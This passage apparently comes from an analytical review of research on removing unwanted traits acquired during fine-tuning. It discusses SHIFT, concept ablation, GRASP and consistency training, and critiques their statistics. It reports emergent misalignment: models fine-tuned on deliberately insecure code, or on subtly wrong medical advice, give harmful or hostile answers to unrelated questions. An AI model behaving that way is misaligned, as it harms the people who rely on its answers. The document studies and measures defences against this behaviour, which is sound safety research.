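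The two scores can also expose errors in published results. For the 55 features chosen with gender labels, *Sparse Feature Circuits* gives a gender accuracy of 54.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.9%. If the groups are equal in size and the scores come from the same test, the worst-group accuracy can't be below 68.4%. At least one of the three figures for this method must be slightly off, or the groups weren't exactly equal.

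The researchers say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows in advance what the unintended signal is. This experiment is weak evidence for that claim, because they judged the features themselves and had built the training set around gender. The evidence would be stronger if the judges hadn't known how the training set was made.

### Unwanted traits in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and every example in that dataset may share a trait that the developer doesn't want. In 2025, for example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) discuss this well-known case in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*.

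Another model, GPT-4o, had written the training examples. Its instructions were to write code with hidden vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would. These instructions are the confounder in the causal sense because they produced both the insecure code and the malicious persona, which always occurred together. The persona is the confounder in the looser sense. Betley and colleagues also presented the same insecure code as educational material, which supplied the combination missing from the original data, insecure code without malice. With this version, the harmful answers to other questions did not appear.

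Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning to deal with such cases. As Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe it, the developer identifies a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the unwanted concept, then removes it from the activations during fine-tuning. The label that connects the direction to the concept comes from outside the training data.

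Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see two drawbacks. The developer has to know which concept to look for, and the model may need that concept for the task. Their own method, GRASP, leaves the concept in place but stops the model from becoming more reliant on it:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, by adding a small correction to each of many weight matrices.
2. For each matrix, find the single strongest pattern in the correction.
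3. Discard this fine-tuned model and start again from the original one. At every training step, subtract the part of the update that lies along the strongest pattern.

GRASP uses no labels for the unwanted trait, but it is consistent with the limit derived above because it relies on outside information, namely assumptions about how the trait differs from the task. The trait must push the model in the same direction in every example, while the task varies and pushes it in many directions. The trait must also be unlikely under the original model, so that it produces larger updates.

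Under these assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on how closely the strongest pattern matches the trait. A match of 1 is perfect, and the bound is

match ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√r) − a term that shrinks as the dataset grows

Here m is the size of the task's average push, a is the size of the trait's average push, and r is the number of directions the task is spread over. If the trait's push is ten times as large as the task's, and the task is spread over 25 directions, the middle term is 2 × 0.1/5, or 0.04. With enough data, the match is then at least about 0.96. A more varied task or a more surprising trait can reduce the 0.04, but more data can't remove it.

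The assumptions would fail if the strongest shared pattern were the one the developer wanted the model to learn. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a model on varied texts to give it a consistent, friendly tone, that tone is the strongest shared pattern, so GRASP might remove it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recognise that the bound doesn't apply when the assumptions don't hold, and suggest that developers inspect the pattern and judge whether it is worth removing. SHIFT gets the same kind of information from a person.

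### The trade-off between trait and task

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues test GRASP on three datasets and measure how much of the unwanted trait remains and how well the model does the task. The first dataset is the insecure code, which they use to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The model answers eight general questions 100 times each, and the second column shows the share of coherent answers that are misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or hostile to people. The task is writing insecure code, and the third column shows how often the model does this on 1,000 held-out coding prompts. Before fine-tuning, it did so on 39.9% of them.

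| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, first variant | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, second variant | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

In its first variant, concept ablation removes most of the misalignment but lowers the task score by nine points. GRASP with three passes removes all the measured misalignment and lowers the score by less than two points. The concept-ablation scores seem to come from Casademunt and colleagues' own experiments, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. Even if all 800 answers count, finding no misaligned ones is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% on those eight questions.

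The amount of training matters too. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried blocking a direction they had found with labelled answers. After one pass, 0.6% of answers were misaligned and the task score was 78.8%. After two, misalignment had risen to 3.3% and the task score to 93.6%. Comparing methods at a single stage of training can therefore be misleading.

The second dataset contains 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice. The third contains 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, of which 70% lean to the political right and the rest are neutral, so it isn't fully confounded. The model in both cases has 1.5 billion parameters. The concept ablation here is a version by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues that uses GRASP's unlabelled directions.

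| Method | Medical: misaligned answers | Medical: task (0 to 5) | Finance: right-leaning answers | Finance: task (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | not reported | not reported | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Concept ablation during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Concept ablation only after fine-tuning | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
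| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

On the medical data, no method is best on both measures. GRASP produces fewer misaligned answers than concept ablation during fine-tuning, but scores lower on the task. The difference in misaligned answers is small in absolute terms, about four versus ten out of 800.

On the finance data, GRASP does better than the other fine-tuned models on both measures. It more than halves the political drift that ordinary fine-tuning causes. But the model gave better financial advice and had less political slant before any fine-tuning, so a developer who cared about these two measures would not fine-tune it.

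None of the three experiments varies the task and the trait independently, as a balanced test would. They measure the trait on general questions and the task on questions like those in training, so a model that is malicious whenever it writes code and harmless otherwise would get a perfect result. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues deliberately accept this for the medical data. There the bad advice is itself the task, so they want the model to keep giving it on medical questions and to behave well elsewhere. Their results therefore show how far a trait spreads beyond the training topic, but not whether the model has learned the task without the trait.

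### Restaurant reviews with only counterexamples in the test

The label and the confounder are easier to separate in a classification task. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) built one from restaurant reviews. They kept positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't, which gave them 4,038 fully aligned reviews, and fine-tuned language models on half of these. The test set is an extreme reversed test, with 4,279 reviews that break the pattern and none that follow it.

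After fine-tuning, models followed the pattern on an average of 40.3% of test reviews, for example by calling a negative review positive when it mentioned ambiance. This average excludes runs in which fine-tuning failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, so it doesn't show how often training data without counterexamples lead to a shortcut.

The objection that the choice is unspecified is weaker here, because the prompt asks for "the sentiment of this review". A language model has seen the word "sentiment" many times before fine-tuning, so the prompt provides information about the target from outside the fine-tuning data. A model that still bases its answer on ambiance is not following part of its instructions.

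If every answer counts as either positive or negative, following the pattern on 40.3% of conflicting reviews means that C is 59.7%. The difference between label and confounder accuracy on a balanced test would then be C − 1/2, or 9.7 points. So this test is enough to show that the models' answers match sentiment more often than ambiance. But it can't give either accuracy on its own, because that requires A. Two imaginary models with the same result illustrate the problem:

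| Model | Follows the pattern on conflicting reviews | Right on aligned reviews | Balanced test, sentiment | Balanced test, ambiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores ambiance but often misreads sentiment | 40.3% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 50.0% |
| Makes mistakes only when ambiance is misleading | 40.3% | 100% | 79.9% | 70.2% |

The first model needs to get better at reading reviews, and the second needs to stop using ambiance. Always giving the same answer can also affect the result. A model that calls every review positive follows the pattern on reviews that mention ambiance and breaks it on the others, so its score depends on how many of each the test contains.

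This matters for the paper's main question, which is whether consistency training changes unwanted behaviour. Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to related inputs, usually without human labels. Africa and Mani tried seven methods. Five of them train the model on its own answers, and these changed the average rate of following the pattern by less than four points in either direction. Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training has no systematic effect on this shortcut. But the test wouldn't show whether the models had also become better or worse at ordinary reviews.

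A sixth method, activation consistency training, trains the model so that its internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue resembles its activity on a clean version. It raised the rate by 9.5 points on average, although the effect wasn't statistically significant. Adding that to the overall average of 40.3% gives about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Across all the behaviours in the study, models trained with this method also averaged only 28% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. The five other methods averaged about 52%.

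The rise could therefore mean that the models relied more on ambiance or that the training had damaged them. Results on aligned reviews would help to separate the two:

| Explanation for a rate of 50% | Right on aligned reviews | Balanced test, sentiment | Balanced test, ambiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The model relies more on ambiance | 100% | 75% | 75% |

Large falls are easier to interpret, because guessing would push the rate towards 50%. The methods that use self-generated answers reduced the rate in nine of ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 25.5 points across all ten. Those models probably got better at reading the conflicting reviews. Other explanations are possible, such as a model learning to do the opposite of what ambiance suggests, or giving more middling scores on the scale from 0 to 4.

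The test also measures the rate on conflicting reviews more precisely than a balanced test of the same size would. With 4,279 conflicting reviews, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 points if only half of the reviews were conflicting. Africa and Mani could keep that precision and also estimate A by adding aligned reviews not used in any training. Five hundred aligned reviews would be enough to measure A to within about four points.
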